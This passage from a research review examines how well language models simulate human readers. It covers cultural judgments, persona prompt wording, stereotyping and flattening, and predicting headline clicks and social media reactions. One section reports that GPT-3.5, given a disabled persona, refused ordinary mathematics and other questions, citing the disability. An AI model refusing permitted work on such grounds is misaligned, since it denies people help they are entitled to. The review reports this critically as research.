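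The models performed much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which gives models more to learn from. About 70% of the survey's respondents were students, and the samples weren't nationally representative. But even when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students and compared its estimates with students' ratings, the correlation was only .30.

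When given no country name, the models defaulted to their own idea of an American. Their estimates were closest to the ones they gave for the United States (second closest in one model), but not especially close to Americans' actual answers.

Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or fail to use it. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) offers some evidence from a different task. Adding a cultural context to the prompt left average agreement near zero (τ = .05, where 1 is perfect agreement), and asking the model to reason first made it slightly negative. Also adding contrasting examples for each country raised it to .32. This again suggests that information helps more than the label, although worked examples also show a model how to answer, and GPT-4o didn't benefit from them.

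Changing the prompt language is another way to draw out what a model knows. When Eriksson and colleagues wrote the prompts in the language of each society's survey, the correlations rose by .04 to .12. In two of the four models, however, the extra differences between societies didn't match the real ones any better. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, so only the country name distinguished the two countries' prompts, and none of the four models reproduced the real difference between the countries in either English or Arabic.

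## How the wording of a profile changes the simulated reader

A researcher can describe the same reader to a model in many ways. They can tell the model "You are a Hispanic woman", ask it to think of such a woman, give it an interview in which she states her gender and ethnicity, or identify her only as Ms. Garcia. If the model's answers change with the wording, some of what looks like a group's view comes from the prompt.

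Beck and colleagues tested the effect of wording on older models by rewriting the question and keeping the profile the same. A paraphrase changed up to 35% of a model's labels, and a version with only the profile and the text changed up to 95%. Rewording also changed labels when the question had no profile, and sometimes changed more of them. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the paraphrase changed 19% of the toxicity labels without a profile and 10% with one.

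Beck and colleagues also found accuracy gains of up to eight percentage points when they pooled the answers from several profiles by majority vote. Some of these gains can't have come from describing the annotators. Five of the seven datasets didn't record the annotators' backgrounds, so the researchers borrowed profiles from another dataset. The borrowed profiles raised one model's accuracy on toxic comments from 58% to 64%, though the people they described had never rated those comments. Pooling five answers may have helped regardless of what the profiles contained. On two datasets about the stance a text takes, accuracy fell by one to five points.

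### One reader, nine prompts

Beck and colleagues showed that wording matters but did not establish which wording works best. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested this more systematically and on newer models. They combined each of three ways of giving the model a role ("you are", third person and interview) with each of three ways of conveying identity (a title and surname, a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", or listed categories such as "gender 'female'"). They wrote each of the nine combinations in two phrasings to separate the effects of format from those of incidental wording.

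The five instruction-tuned models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups, one for each combination of five ethnicities and three genders. They also answered 100 opinion-survey questions as members of eight of those groups. Only the survey answers had a human reference group for comparison.

Lutz and colleagues measured stereotyping in the texts by counting *marked words*, which appear significantly more often in a group's texts than in those of White or male profiles. They measured survey error with the Wasserstein distance (also called the earth mover's distance). In the table, the name columns compare using a name with using a phrase, and the interview columns compare the interview format with "you are". Negative numbers are improvements, and an asterisk marks a significant change in survey distance. All the changes in marked words are significant.

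| Model | Marked words: name | Marked words: interview | Survey distance: name | Survey distance: interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −14.2 | −11.6 | .000 | −.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −6.1 | +.005* | −.019* |
| OLMo 2 32B | −5.6 | −3.7 | −.010* | −.013* |
| OLMo 2 7B | −4.5 | −3.5 | +.003 | −.009* |
| Gemma 3 27B | −18.9 | −15.3 | +.001 | −.006* |

Names and interviews both made the texts less stereotyped in every model. Listing categories also reduced stereotyping, though less than names did, while the third person made little difference. The effect on survey answers was much smaller. The interview format brought four models' answers closer to those of real respondents, but its largest effect was .019, in a model whose answers were about .20 away from White men's under the "you are" format. Names brought one model's answers closer to real respondents', moved another's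 further away and left three about the same.

Combining the two best formats, the interview and the name, didn't give the benefits of both. In OLMo 2 7B, the model closest to the real respondents, the interview format cut the average survey distance from .14 to .12 when the profile used a phrase or listed categories, but the distance stayed at .14 when the profile used a name.

Fewer marked words in the written texts mean fewer group-specific patterns, but not necessarily a more accurate portrait. Lutz and colleagues assumed that self-descriptions *should not* differ by race or gender alone, and they didn't collect any from real people. A name could reduce stereotyping simply because the model makes less use of the identity the name implies, which would also fit the lack of improvement on the survey.

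Names can also change other details of the simulated reader. The Black surnames included Jeanbaptiste and Diallo, and the models sometimes portrayed people with such names as living in France. The interview format made some models more likely to drop the role and answer as an AI assistant, and Gemma did so every time for certain groups. Lutz and colleagues removed those answers before measuring stereotypes, so Gemma's good interview scores cover only the cases in which it stayed in role.

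Lutz and colleagues compared interview-style profiles with other profile formats, while the 23-model study by Occhipinti and colleagues compared them with no profile at all. In the 23-model study, interview-style profiles made instruction-tuned models match every group worse. The two results may not conflict, since the interview could be the best of several formats and still do worse than leaving the profile out.

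### Which readers came out worst

The self-descriptions were most stereotyped or least varied for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern profiles. For example, the marked words for Hispanic women included "vibrant" and "proud", and those for Middle Eastern men included "hospitality" and "faith". White men also had marked words, such as "beer" and "straightforward".

Some models switched to Spanish. When prompted in English to think of a Hispanic person, OLMo 2 32B wrote 99% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English. With the interview format, it wrote all of them in English. But the interview format didn't help Llama 3.1 8B, whose share of non-English self-descriptions was 8% with "you are" and 13% with the interview.

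The ranking was different in the survey, where all five models were closest to Black respondents and furthest from White ones. The gap was .030 to .041, larger than the effect of any format. But when Lutz and colleagues checked only whether a model's most likely answer matched the group's most common one, most models did best for Asian respondents and White women. Which group a model simulates worst therefore depends on whether the user needs the group's typical answer or the whole distribution of its answers.

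The same distinction helps explain why the smaller model in both the Llama and OLMo families came closer to the human distributions. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers for most groups and formats because they were far too certain. In 88% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B put more than 99.9% of its probability on one option. It was still good at identifying the majority's answer, but it seems unable to predict how much people in a group disagree.

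These scores come from raw token probabilities, which can make a model look worse than its written answers would. Lutz and colleagues checked OLMo 2 7B, the model that did best, by sampling 100 answers per question, and the two methods agreed closely. This supports that model's score, but the check was more important for the large models. Their result is good evidence that a larger model won't necessarily give a better distribution, but weaker evidence that small models understand groups better.

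### The same facts in a different order

Even the order of the facts in a profile may matter. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the demographics and ideology of 200 real survey respondents and asked it for the respondents' views on 30 policies. They repeated this with the same facts, worded the same way, in 100 random orders.

The highest and lowest estimates of public support for a policy differed by 5.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and by more than ten points for 13 of the 30 policies. For instance, estimated support for allowing abortion only after rape or incest or to save the mother's life was 21% with one order and 41% with another.

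These are the extremes of 100 runs, so a typical change was much smaller. The standard deviation was usually about two points, and some of that could occur by chance even with a fixed order. If 200 independent answers average 31% support, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points. The abortion question's standard deviation was 4.0, more than chance should produce, but most of the others were below the limits for their own averages. Repeating one order 100 times would show how much of the variation comes from the order itself.

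Shor and colleagues ran this test only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, so it doesn't show how sensitive current models are. Anyone running a simulated poll can easily check their own model by shuffling the order of the details in the profile. Averaging the results across orders reduces the noise, but it can't correct an error that appears in every order.

### The model behind the profile

The choice of model can affect judgments more than the profile does. In the study by Beck and colleagues, switching the profile between a man and a woman changed a model's overall mix of toxicity labels only slightly, while switching models changed it a lot.

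Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, found a similar result in free writing. They built simulated social networks using five models and 43 characters taken from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The models wrote 145,090 posts and comments in character. A simple classifier that used only the words in a text identified which model wrote it 92% of the time and which character it was written as 33% of the time.

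Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would identify the model 20% of the time and the character 2% of the time. The characters clearly affected the text. But the classifier still identified the model 90% of the time when the text came from a character that wasn't in its training data, so each model kept its own style across roles. GLM-4, for example, often wrote "beautifully captures", whichever character it was playing.

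The model behind an account also affected how other simulated users responded to its posts. In networks that mixed four models, the model explained 32% of the variance in comments per post, while the character explained 6%. These characters were AI agents with bios and sample posts, not readers described by age or race, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, the result suggests that a simulated audience run on one model will share that model's tendencies, even if its profiles vary widely. Mixing models would add variety, but much of it would come from the models rather than the reader profiles.

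### Measuring exaggeration

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a way to detect caricature in simulated writing. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 kinds of people. They compared the text for each identity and topic with two defaults, one written as an unspecified "person" on the same topic and one written as the same identity with no topic.

A classifier first tries to tell the simulated text from that of the unspecified person. If it can't, the text isn't a caricature. If it can, the next step is to find the words that distinguish the two defaults and use them to define an axis running from the topic to the identity. Let c be a text's average similarity to the identity end of that axis:

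exaggeration = (c with identity and topic − c with topic only) / (c with identity only − c with topic only)

A score of 0 means the text resembles anybody's comment on the topic, and a score of 1 means it resembles text written as that identity with no topic given. If the three values of c are .40, .10 and .50, in the order of the formula, the score is .30/.40 = .75. Most of the text's distance from an ordinary comment then reflects the identity rather than the topic. For example, a simulated nonbinary person asked to comment on computers and electronics writes mainly about identity.

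On the forum, the scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people, and lowest for men and women. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, probably because they give the model less to write about besides the identity. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend specific topics. This is encouraging for the use of simulated readers, because they usually respond to a particular text.

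The score doesn't use any human writing, so it can't show whether real members of the group would mention their identity just as often. It can also miss a stereotype that fits the topic-free default. For example, the simulated women had low scores, although their default texts included a delighted review of a vacuum cleaner.

Exaggerated differences between groups are easier to measure when human ratings are available, because the simulated difference can be divided by the real one. A ratio above 1 means that the model exaggerates the difference, and a ratio near 0 means that the simulated groups barely differ. For Black and White readers, the ratio is about 1.5 in the instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings.

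*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gave three models a questionnaire about gender and sex diversity under profiles that varied in gender and ethnicity, and found almost no differences between profiles. If the real groups disagree on these questions, the models failed to simulate them, even though the similar answers may look like an absence of bias.

### Outsiders' descriptions and flattened groups

A simulated reader can also differ from its group by sounding like an outsider's idea of the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, call this *misportrayal* and attribute it to how models learn. Online text rarely comes with its author's race, gender or disability, and when a text does name an identity, the author is often an outsider describing the group. Naming an identity in a prompt may therefore lead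 the model to draw more on what others have written about these people than on what they have written themselves.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models given an identity profile answer more like members of that group or like outsiders imitating them. They recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities. Some participants answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models then answered the same questions when given identity profiles, and the researchers used six measures to compare each model's answers with both sets of human answers.

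When the models were asked what it is like to be a member of the group, their answers for White people were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The same was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for nonbinary people. On political questions, the pattern held for people with impaired vision and nonbinary people but mostly disappeared for White people. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision discussing immigration, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

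The effect didn't appear when people and models judged whether messages were toxic, the task most relevant to this report. The profiles made little difference to those judgments, so they could do little to make the models' answers resemble outsiders' imitations. However, the test used only three messages, and larger studies have found that profiles do change offensiveness ratings. It is still unknown whether those changes reflect outsiders' beliefs. A researcher could find out by asking people to guess another group's ratings and checking whether the simulated ratings are closer to the guesses or to the group's own ratings.

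Wang and colleagues measured flattening by comparing the variety in 100 model answers with that in 100 human answers. They counted rare words and phrases, calculated how far apart the answers were in meaning, and counted how many options on a five-point scale the answers covered. On nearly every measure, the answers from all four models varied less than people's did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five options. The scale comparison is a little uneven because people placed their own answers on the scale, while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers. The measures of wording and meaning don't have this problem.

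The evidence for flattening is stronger than the explanation Wang and colleagues give for it. They attribute it to the standard training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. But a model scores best on that objective by matching how common each possible continuation is, not by putting all its probability on the most common one. Later training to follow instructions is a more likely cause, since base models, which haven't had that training, spread their probability much more widely. That would make flattening easier to fix than Wang and colleagues expect.

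One of the remedies tested was to replace "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name such as Darnell Pierre. This usually moved the answers closer to what members of the group wrote, though not all the way. Names helped less for White people. The proposed explanation is that names often appear beside text that the named person wrote, while labels often appear in text about the group.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not fix flattening. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 matched people only in the number of rare words it used, and only because it had started writing nonsense.

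Demographic profiles proved unnecessary for users who only want a wide range of responses, such as ideas about how a new app might cause harm. Random personal details, such as having a cat named George, usually produced at least as much variety. But users can't tell from this variety how common each response would be among real people.

### How a group can be exaggerated and flattened at once

A simulation can exaggerate the differences *between* groups while flattening the differences *within* them. In the invented example below, two groups rate a comment from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive).

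| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group A | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| Real group B | 5% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 15% | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| Simulated group A | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Simulated group B | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 3.80 | 0.40 |

The real groups differ by 0.35 points on average and the simulated groups by 1.00, so the simulation exaggerates the difference almost threefold. The standard deviation within each simulated group is less than half that of the corresponding real group.

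Together, the two errors make group membership seem far more important than it is. If the groups are the same size, membership explains about 3% of the variance in the real ratings and 61% in the simulated ones. The 3% in this example is close to the figure Hu and Collier found for the POPQUORN annotators. Group B is more easily offended on average, but if we pick one person from each group at random, the member of group A finds the comment more offensive 29% of the time in the real ratings and never in the simulated ones.

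An overall average would hide the problem, because the simulated readers seem to match the real ones well when both groups are combined, with a mean of 3.30 compared with 3.18. Fixing one error also wouldn't fix the other. Spreading out the simulated answers around each group's mean would leave the gap between the two means at 1.00, and moving the means closer together would leave the answers within each group too uniform.

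### When a profile makes the model reason worse

A profile can also make a model worse at tasks where identity shouldn't matter. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested four models with 19 demographic profiles on 24 datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, law and programming. GPT-3.5's scores were on average 33% lower with the profile of a physically disabled person than with that of an able-bodied person. Refusals to answer, which often cited the disability, made up 58% of its errors under the disabled profile. Yet the same model's response to a direct question was that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

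GPT-4 Turbo was less affected, with a significant loss on at least one dataset for 42% of the profiles, compared with 80% for the main version of GPT-3.5. That standard is easy to meet, because with 24 datasets some losses can look significant by chance. The instructions may also have contributed to the problem, since one of the three told the model to mirror the person's "knowledge and abilities", which could lead it to guess what those abilities are. The guess that a disabled person is bad at mathematics is still unjustified, but a plainer profile might cause smaller losses.

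A later test, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), found much less of this. It gave newer models profiles on a broad exam benchmark and reports negligible, mostly random differences in accuracy. In high-school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% as a "human", 36% as a "person" and 31% as a "female", so the near-synonyms "human" and "person" differed more than "human" and "female" did. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) warns that this kind of instability can look like bias. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* did find signs of bias when the models graded a user's answer, and stronger signs when they gave advice on salary negotiations.

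Profiles still affect newer models when the question touches on the reader's identity. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models and found that profiles made them up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models given political profiles were up to 90% more likely to evaluate evidence about gun control correctly when the evidence supported the profile's side. Prompts meant to remove the bias mostly failed.

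As with political profiles in content moderation, this is a fault in a neutral assistant but not necessarily in a simulated partisan.

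## Headlines: simulated readers compared with real clicks

The comparisons so far mostly used what readers said, but someone who says they dislike sensational headlines may still click on them. To compare simulated readers with real clicks on headlines, researchers often use records from Upworthy, an American media company.

### The Upworthy archive

Upworthy's writers and editors prepared several headlines for each article, paired them with images, and showed the combinations to randomly chosen visitors to see which drew the most clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the results of 32,487 of these tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests cover 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks, or about 15 clicks per thousand views.

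The archive's main strength is random assignment. If two headlines for the same article appeared with the same image, a clear difference in clicks probably comes from the wording. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues) used these randomized comparisons to estimate how negative and emotional words affect clicks.

The archive records only the total views and clicks for each version. Researchers can therefore test whether a simulated audience predicts the behaviour of all visitors together, but not whether a simulated 57-year-old woman clicks on the same headlines as real women of that age. Upworthy's staff also believed that the audience changed from test to test. For example, when an article about a celebrity spread on social media, that celebrity's fans could make up most of the day's visitors. Editors watched the results arrive and decided when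 to stop a test, so some apparent winners may have been partly lucky.

In a 2024 correction, Matias and colleagues reported a more serious fault in part of the archive. Upworthy's website had probably failed to assign headlines at random between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. They believe a cache, which stores pages to handle heavy traffic, was sending out only one version at a time. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total, and they advise researchers to exclude the whole period from studies of cause and effect. On the archive's website, the team reports that it worked with the researchers behind six published studies and found no material change in their findings.

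### Ten detailed readers against a generic one

In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, Maiorano (2026) used the archive to test a panel of ten simulated readers. Each profile gave an age group, a gender, a main social media platform, a level of interest in news and a short description of habits. One described a 57-year-old woman who mostly uses Facebook and clicks on emotional stories. Given a profile and a single headline, the model estimated how likely that reader was to click, from 0 to 1.

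Maiorano compared the panel with a generic reader, which the prompt described only as a typical American who read news on social media in 2014. This description is still a reader profile, so the experiment compares detailed profiles with a vague one and does not include a model without a profile. Each of the ten panel readers scored every headline three times and the generic reader scored it thirty times, so both averages used thirty scores per headline.

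Maiorano selected 190 tests in which one headline clearly beat every other, out of 1,695 with enough views. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 scored the headlines, and each model had complete scores for 188 tests. In the table, *captured lift* is where the chosen headline's click rate falls between the lowest (0) and highest (1) in its test.

| | Gemini: panel | Gemini: generic reader | GPT-4.1: panel | GPT-4.1: generic reader |
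|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the most-clicked headline | 39.1% | 54.8% | 42.0% | 61.7% |
| Picked the least-clicked headline | 43.4% | 47.5% | 43.1% | 52.1% |
| Captured lift | .46 | .59 | .47 | .65 |
| Kendall's τ | .082 | .336 | .088 | .345 |

The generic reader found the winning headline more often than the panel did, by 15.7 percentage points with Gemini and 19.7 with GPT-4.1. The panel still did better than random guessing, which would find the winner about 30% of the time in a larger selection of 399 tests that includes these 190. The difference in finding the worst headline was smaller, and its 95% interval included zero for both models.

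Kendall's τ measures how well a model ranks all the headlines in a test:

τ = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

Here C is the number of headline pairs the model orders correctly, and D is the number it orders incorrectly. T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the model's scores, and T₂ is the number tied only in their click rates. Without ties, a τ of .345 means about 67% of pairs are in the right order, and a τ of .088 means about 54%. The panel's interval included zero with both models, so its rankings may have been no better than chance.

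Ties make Gemini's τ harder to interpret. In 51 of the 188 tests, its generic reader gave every headline the same average score; the panel did so in only three. The formula then divides by zero, so Maiorano left those tests out of the average. The generic reader's .336 covers only the tests in which its average scores differed. Counting the other 51 as zero would lower the figure to about .25, which is still three times the panel's.

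The figures for picking the winner include tied tests, because Maiorano gave a complete tie the same credit as a random guess. Gemini's generic reader beat the panel even though it was effectively guessing in more than a quarter of the tests. Using ten different profiles made ties rare, but the finer distinctions between headlines mostly didn't match the clicks. GPT-4.1 showed a similar gap with no complete ties, so ties can't explain the result.

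The randomization fault matters more. Of the 190 tests, 42 fell in the faulty period. Without them, the generic reader still led at picking winners, by 11.4 points with Gemini and 22.4 with GPT-4.1. But its lead in τ with Gemini dropped from .222 to .157, with a 95% interval from −.030 to .346. Because that interval includes zero, Gemini's ranking result is uncertain, although having fewer tests also widened the interval. With GPT-4.1, the lead in τ rose slightly, from .257 to .272.

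### Possible reasons for the panel's poor result

Maiorano's method of pooling the scores probably doesn't explain why the ten readers did worse than the generic reader. In an earlier run on the 399 tests, Maiorano tried six ways of combining the ten readers' scores, including the median and a vote between each pair of headlines. The best picked the winning headline 39.3% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the generic reader.

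The habits in the profiles may be part of the problem. Six of the ten profiles mention some resistance to hype, such as a low tolerance for clickbait or a tendency to avoid headlines that feel like tricks. Many people would describe themselves this way, but Upworthy became popular with that kind of headline. A model that follows such a profile could rate the headlines that real readers clicked lower. This is only a guess, because Maiorano didn't separate the effects of the demographics, the habits and the role-play. Rerunning the panel without the habits would test it.

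The panel did better on Reddit. Maiorano took images that people had posted several times to the same forum under different titles, and tested whether the simulated readers could pick the title with the highest share of upvotes. The panel picked it 40.3% of the time and the generic reader 30.2%. But neither ranked the titles better than chance overall, and the posts went up at different times, which affects votes regardless of the title. The comparison also counted the first title listed as the model's choice when scores tied, which could have hurt the generic reader if it tied as often as it did on Upworthy's headlines.

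These results cover only one panel of ten profiles, and a better-chosen ten might do better. Maiorano had already examined the outcomes of these tests, so the study is exploratory. The prompts described someone scrolling through social media, but the real visitors were on Upworthy's own website and saw an image that the models didn't. Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools that simulate reactions to marketing copy, although the result counts against a common design for them. Anyone selling a detailed panel should at least show that it does better than a generic reader described in one line.

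### Asking a model and training it on clicks

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) compares asking a model about headlines with training the same model on clicks. Jung and An both work at the company Sigmine. They left out the faulty period and used pairs of headlines that had the same article, image and opening paragraph but clearly different click rates. They trained the models on tests from before October 2014 and had them predict the winners of 2,892 later pairs. Guessing would be right half the time.

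| Method | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline had the higher click rate | 57.0% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked as a media expert | 72.1% |
| Classifier based on sentence embeddings | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

To get the 86.5% result, Jung and An gave the model up to eight headlines from one test as lettered options and asked which one readers had clicked the most. They then adjusted a small set of added weights until the model's probability for each letter matched that headline's click share. A headline's click share is its click rate divided by the sum of the click rates of all the headlines shown. Two headlines with click rates of 1.2% and 0.3% would have target probabilities of 80% and 20%.

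They also tried a version that learned from the raw numbers of views and clicks:

predicted click rate = σ(a + ℓ)

Here ℓ is how strongly the model prefers "click" to "skip" for the headline, a is the appeal of the article, and σ turns the sum into a rate between 0 and 1. Including the term a keeps the model from attributing clicks to the headline that the article would have received anyway. This version reached 87.4%, but the 0.9-point difference was not statistically significant, so it failed Jung and An's preregistered test.

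Training made far more difference than model size. The trained model with 0.6 billion parameters beat Opus by 11 points. Giving the prompted models more help didn't close the gap. Showing Sonnet 5.5 ten similar pairs and their real winners before each question raised its accuracy from 62.8% to 71.2%. On a subset of 600 pairs, Opus reached 73.7% with more reasoning and a vote over five answers.

The prompt behind Opus's 72.1% addressed it as an expert in online media and told it that Upworthy had run the tests, so the score doesn't show how well Opus simulates a reader. Jung and An asked three other models both to predict the winner and to answer as readers on 2,292 of the pairs, and all three were less accurate when they answered as readers. Sonnet 5.5 fell from 68.0% to 65.5%, Haiku 5.5 from 61.4% to 51.1%, and an instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B from 56.5% to 51.8%. Someone who wants to know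 which headline will do better should therefore ask a model for a prediction rather than ask it to play a reader.

More elaborate profiles brought little improvement. Jung and An had Sonnet write eight profiles based on headlines that had won in the training data, gave each profile eight solved examples, and fitted weights to combine their answers. This panel got 71.0% of the 600 pairs right, much better than chance but about the same as Opus with its expert prompt (70.2%). Because the panel had learned from real clicks in several ways, its accuracy is weak evidence that the profiles themselves helped.

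Upworthy published only the winning headlines, so a trained model could have memorised them. To check this, Jung and An gave the untrained 8B model the first half of 600 headlines. It completed one of them exactly, and it recalled winners no better than losers. This can't rule out subtler kinds of memory. Jung and An didn't run the check on the Claude models, but memorising the winners would only have helped those models.

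The 86.5% figure applies to pairs with a clear winner. When the same trained model had to pick the best headline from a whole test, which had about four headlines on average, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The 46% isn't directly comparable to the 61.7% for Maiorano's generic reader, because Maiorano kept only tests in which one headline clearly beat all the others.

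All of these clicks come from one publisher over little more than two years, but Jung and An cite a similar result for likes on tweets. On the PersuasionBench benchmark, GPT-4o, given ten examples, identified the more-liked of two tweets from the same brand 60% to 62% of the time, while a smaller model trained on likes did so 76% to 81% of the time.

### Question headlines and the difference between saying and doing

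Jung and An describe the answers models give when asked as reflecting stated preferences, and the clicks as reflecting revealed preferences. Their clearest example is the question headline. In one test, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%, compared with 0.27% for "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" Opus and the untrained 8B model picked the Batman headline, while the trained model picked the one with more clicks.

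Jung and An chose that pair because both models they asked got it wrong, but the pattern holds more widely. They calculated the correlation between a headline having a question mark and winning. A negative correlation means that question headlines tend to lose.

| | Correlation with a question mark |
|---|---|
| Real clicks | −.174 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | +.075 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline had the higher click rate | +.101 |
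| Claude Opus 5.5, asked as a media expert | −.072 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks and asked which it would click | −.165 |

The untrained 8B model tended to choose the headlines that readers avoided. Opus's choices followed the same pattern as real readers' choices, but less than half as strongly. Random mistakes would explain part of this, because they make a model's correlation weaker than the one in the clicks. But they can't reverse a correlation, as happened with the 8B model, and Opus's correlation was weaker than its accuracy would predict.

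This doesn't establish that the models answered as people would have, because, as Jung and An acknowledge, no one asked human readers which headlines they preferred. People might say they like question headlines and then ignore them, and the 8B model would then be a decent simulation of what readers say. If people said they disliked question headlines, the model would be wrong about both what they say and what they click. The model made the same mistake when asked about click rates, which suggests a false belief about headlines more than an imitation of what readers say.

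The correlation also doesn't show that adding a question mark drives readers away. Upworthy assigned headlines at random, but its writers chose the words, and question headlines may differ from others in more than punctuation. The trained models seem to have learned more than a rule about question marks. When Jung and An removed every question headline from the training data of a related model, its accuracy on pairs with a question mark didn't measurably change.

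### Where click training did not help

Jung and An repeated the comparison on three other kinds of behaviour. For news, the models had to identify which of up to five Microsoft News articles a person had clicked. For watch time, they had to identify which of two short videos one viewer had watched to the end or for longer than about 18 seconds. For likes, they had to classify a video as being in the top or bottom quarter by likes per view. The table compares Sonnet 5.5 with a Qwen3-8B model trained on each kind of data.

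| Behaviour and information given | Chance | Sonnet, asked | 8B model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| News clicks, headlines only | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| News clicks, with the reader's past clicks | 22% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Watch time, captions only | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Watch time, with the viewer's history | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Likes, title and category | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
| Likes, with a description of the images | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |

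For news, knowing what a reader had clicked on before helped much more than training. Providing up to ten of those headlines improved both Sonnet and the trained model by about nine points. On 3,000 new lists, Sonnet scored 38.6% and the trained model 38.1%, so training gave no measurable advantage. The history helped Sonnet with questions about that particular reader, but made no difference when Jung and An asked which article had the highest click rate among all readers.

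A list of past clicks is also a kind of reader profile, though it contains no age, gender or politics. The result suggests that demographic profiles may be weak partly because of the information they contain, and that a model can make good use of a profile that records relevant behaviour. The study didn't test demographic profiles of the same readers, so the two kinds of profile can't be compared directly.

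Watch time was hard to predict with any method, because it's hard to tell from a caption whether a video will hold someone's attention. Including the viewer's history improved Sonnet's predictions by about six points but barely affected the trained model's. Jung and An suspect that their training didn't teach the model to use the history, so the trained model's result isn't good evidence that history matters less for watch time than for news.

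Training clearly helped with predicting likes, but length may explain some of that success. A model that used only length reached 68.6%, not far below the 71.8% that the trained model reached with titles and categories. The trained model's advantage was more convincing when the models also received descriptions of the images. With those descriptions, it scored 78% on 200 new videos, compared with 58% for Sonnet, and it still led by about 15 points when Jung and An compared only videos matched on length.

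Prompted models also gave unstable answers. When Jung and An sent the same questions to the same Claude model through two interfaces, the answers matched for only 64% to 79% of the items, even though accuracy was similar. A single simulated answer is therefore a poor basis for a decision about one headline or video.

### Reactions to posts and to rewritten headlines

Simulated readers have also done worse than simple classifiers at predicting how individuals react to posts. In *LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers*, Bojic, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) built profiles from the survey answers of 1,511 people in Serbia and had 27 models predict whether each person would like, dislike, comment on, share or ignore a post. The models were right 70.7% of the time.

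That accuracy is inflated because some reactions are much more common than others. The journal version, *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026), therefore puts more weight on measures that correct for chance. One is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When predicting whether a reaction was a like or a dislike, the simulated readers scored .29, while a classifier based on word counts scored .36.

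The comparison was uneven because the classifier had learned from other people's reactions, whereas the models received no training for the task. A score of .29 without training data is useful if no such data exist, but it gives little reason to think that role-play adds a special understanding of people. According to the project's website, *Can you out-predict the AI?*, more detailed profiles barely helped, while the choice of model made a difference of 13 percentage points.

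The same website reports that accuracy was 67.9% for positive posts and 54.8% for negative ones. The lower accuracy on negative posts matters because companies and campaigns that test messages on simulated readers often want to know what might provoke a backlash. The participants reacted to the posts in a survey, so these data are closer to stated responses than Upworthy's clicks are.

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) found that simulated readers can overstate the effect of changing a headline. They took opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, and had a language model replace emotional words with milder ones. They then asked 179 Republicans how trustworthy each headline was, whether it told the whole story, and how willing they were to consider its perspective. The rewriting had no effect on any of the three answers. But all six OpenAI models tested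 showed a clear effect when they simulated readers with the same demographic profiles.

In a second experiment, the language model changed the framing of each headline as well as the words. This time, conservatives responded more favourably, and the simulated readers mostly predicted the direction of the effects correctly. However, they overestimated some effects, and three models predicted that liberals would react badly, which didn't happen. All six models also predicted that the rewriting would work better on people who identified strongly with their political side, but Feroz and Kunst found no such difference among real participants.

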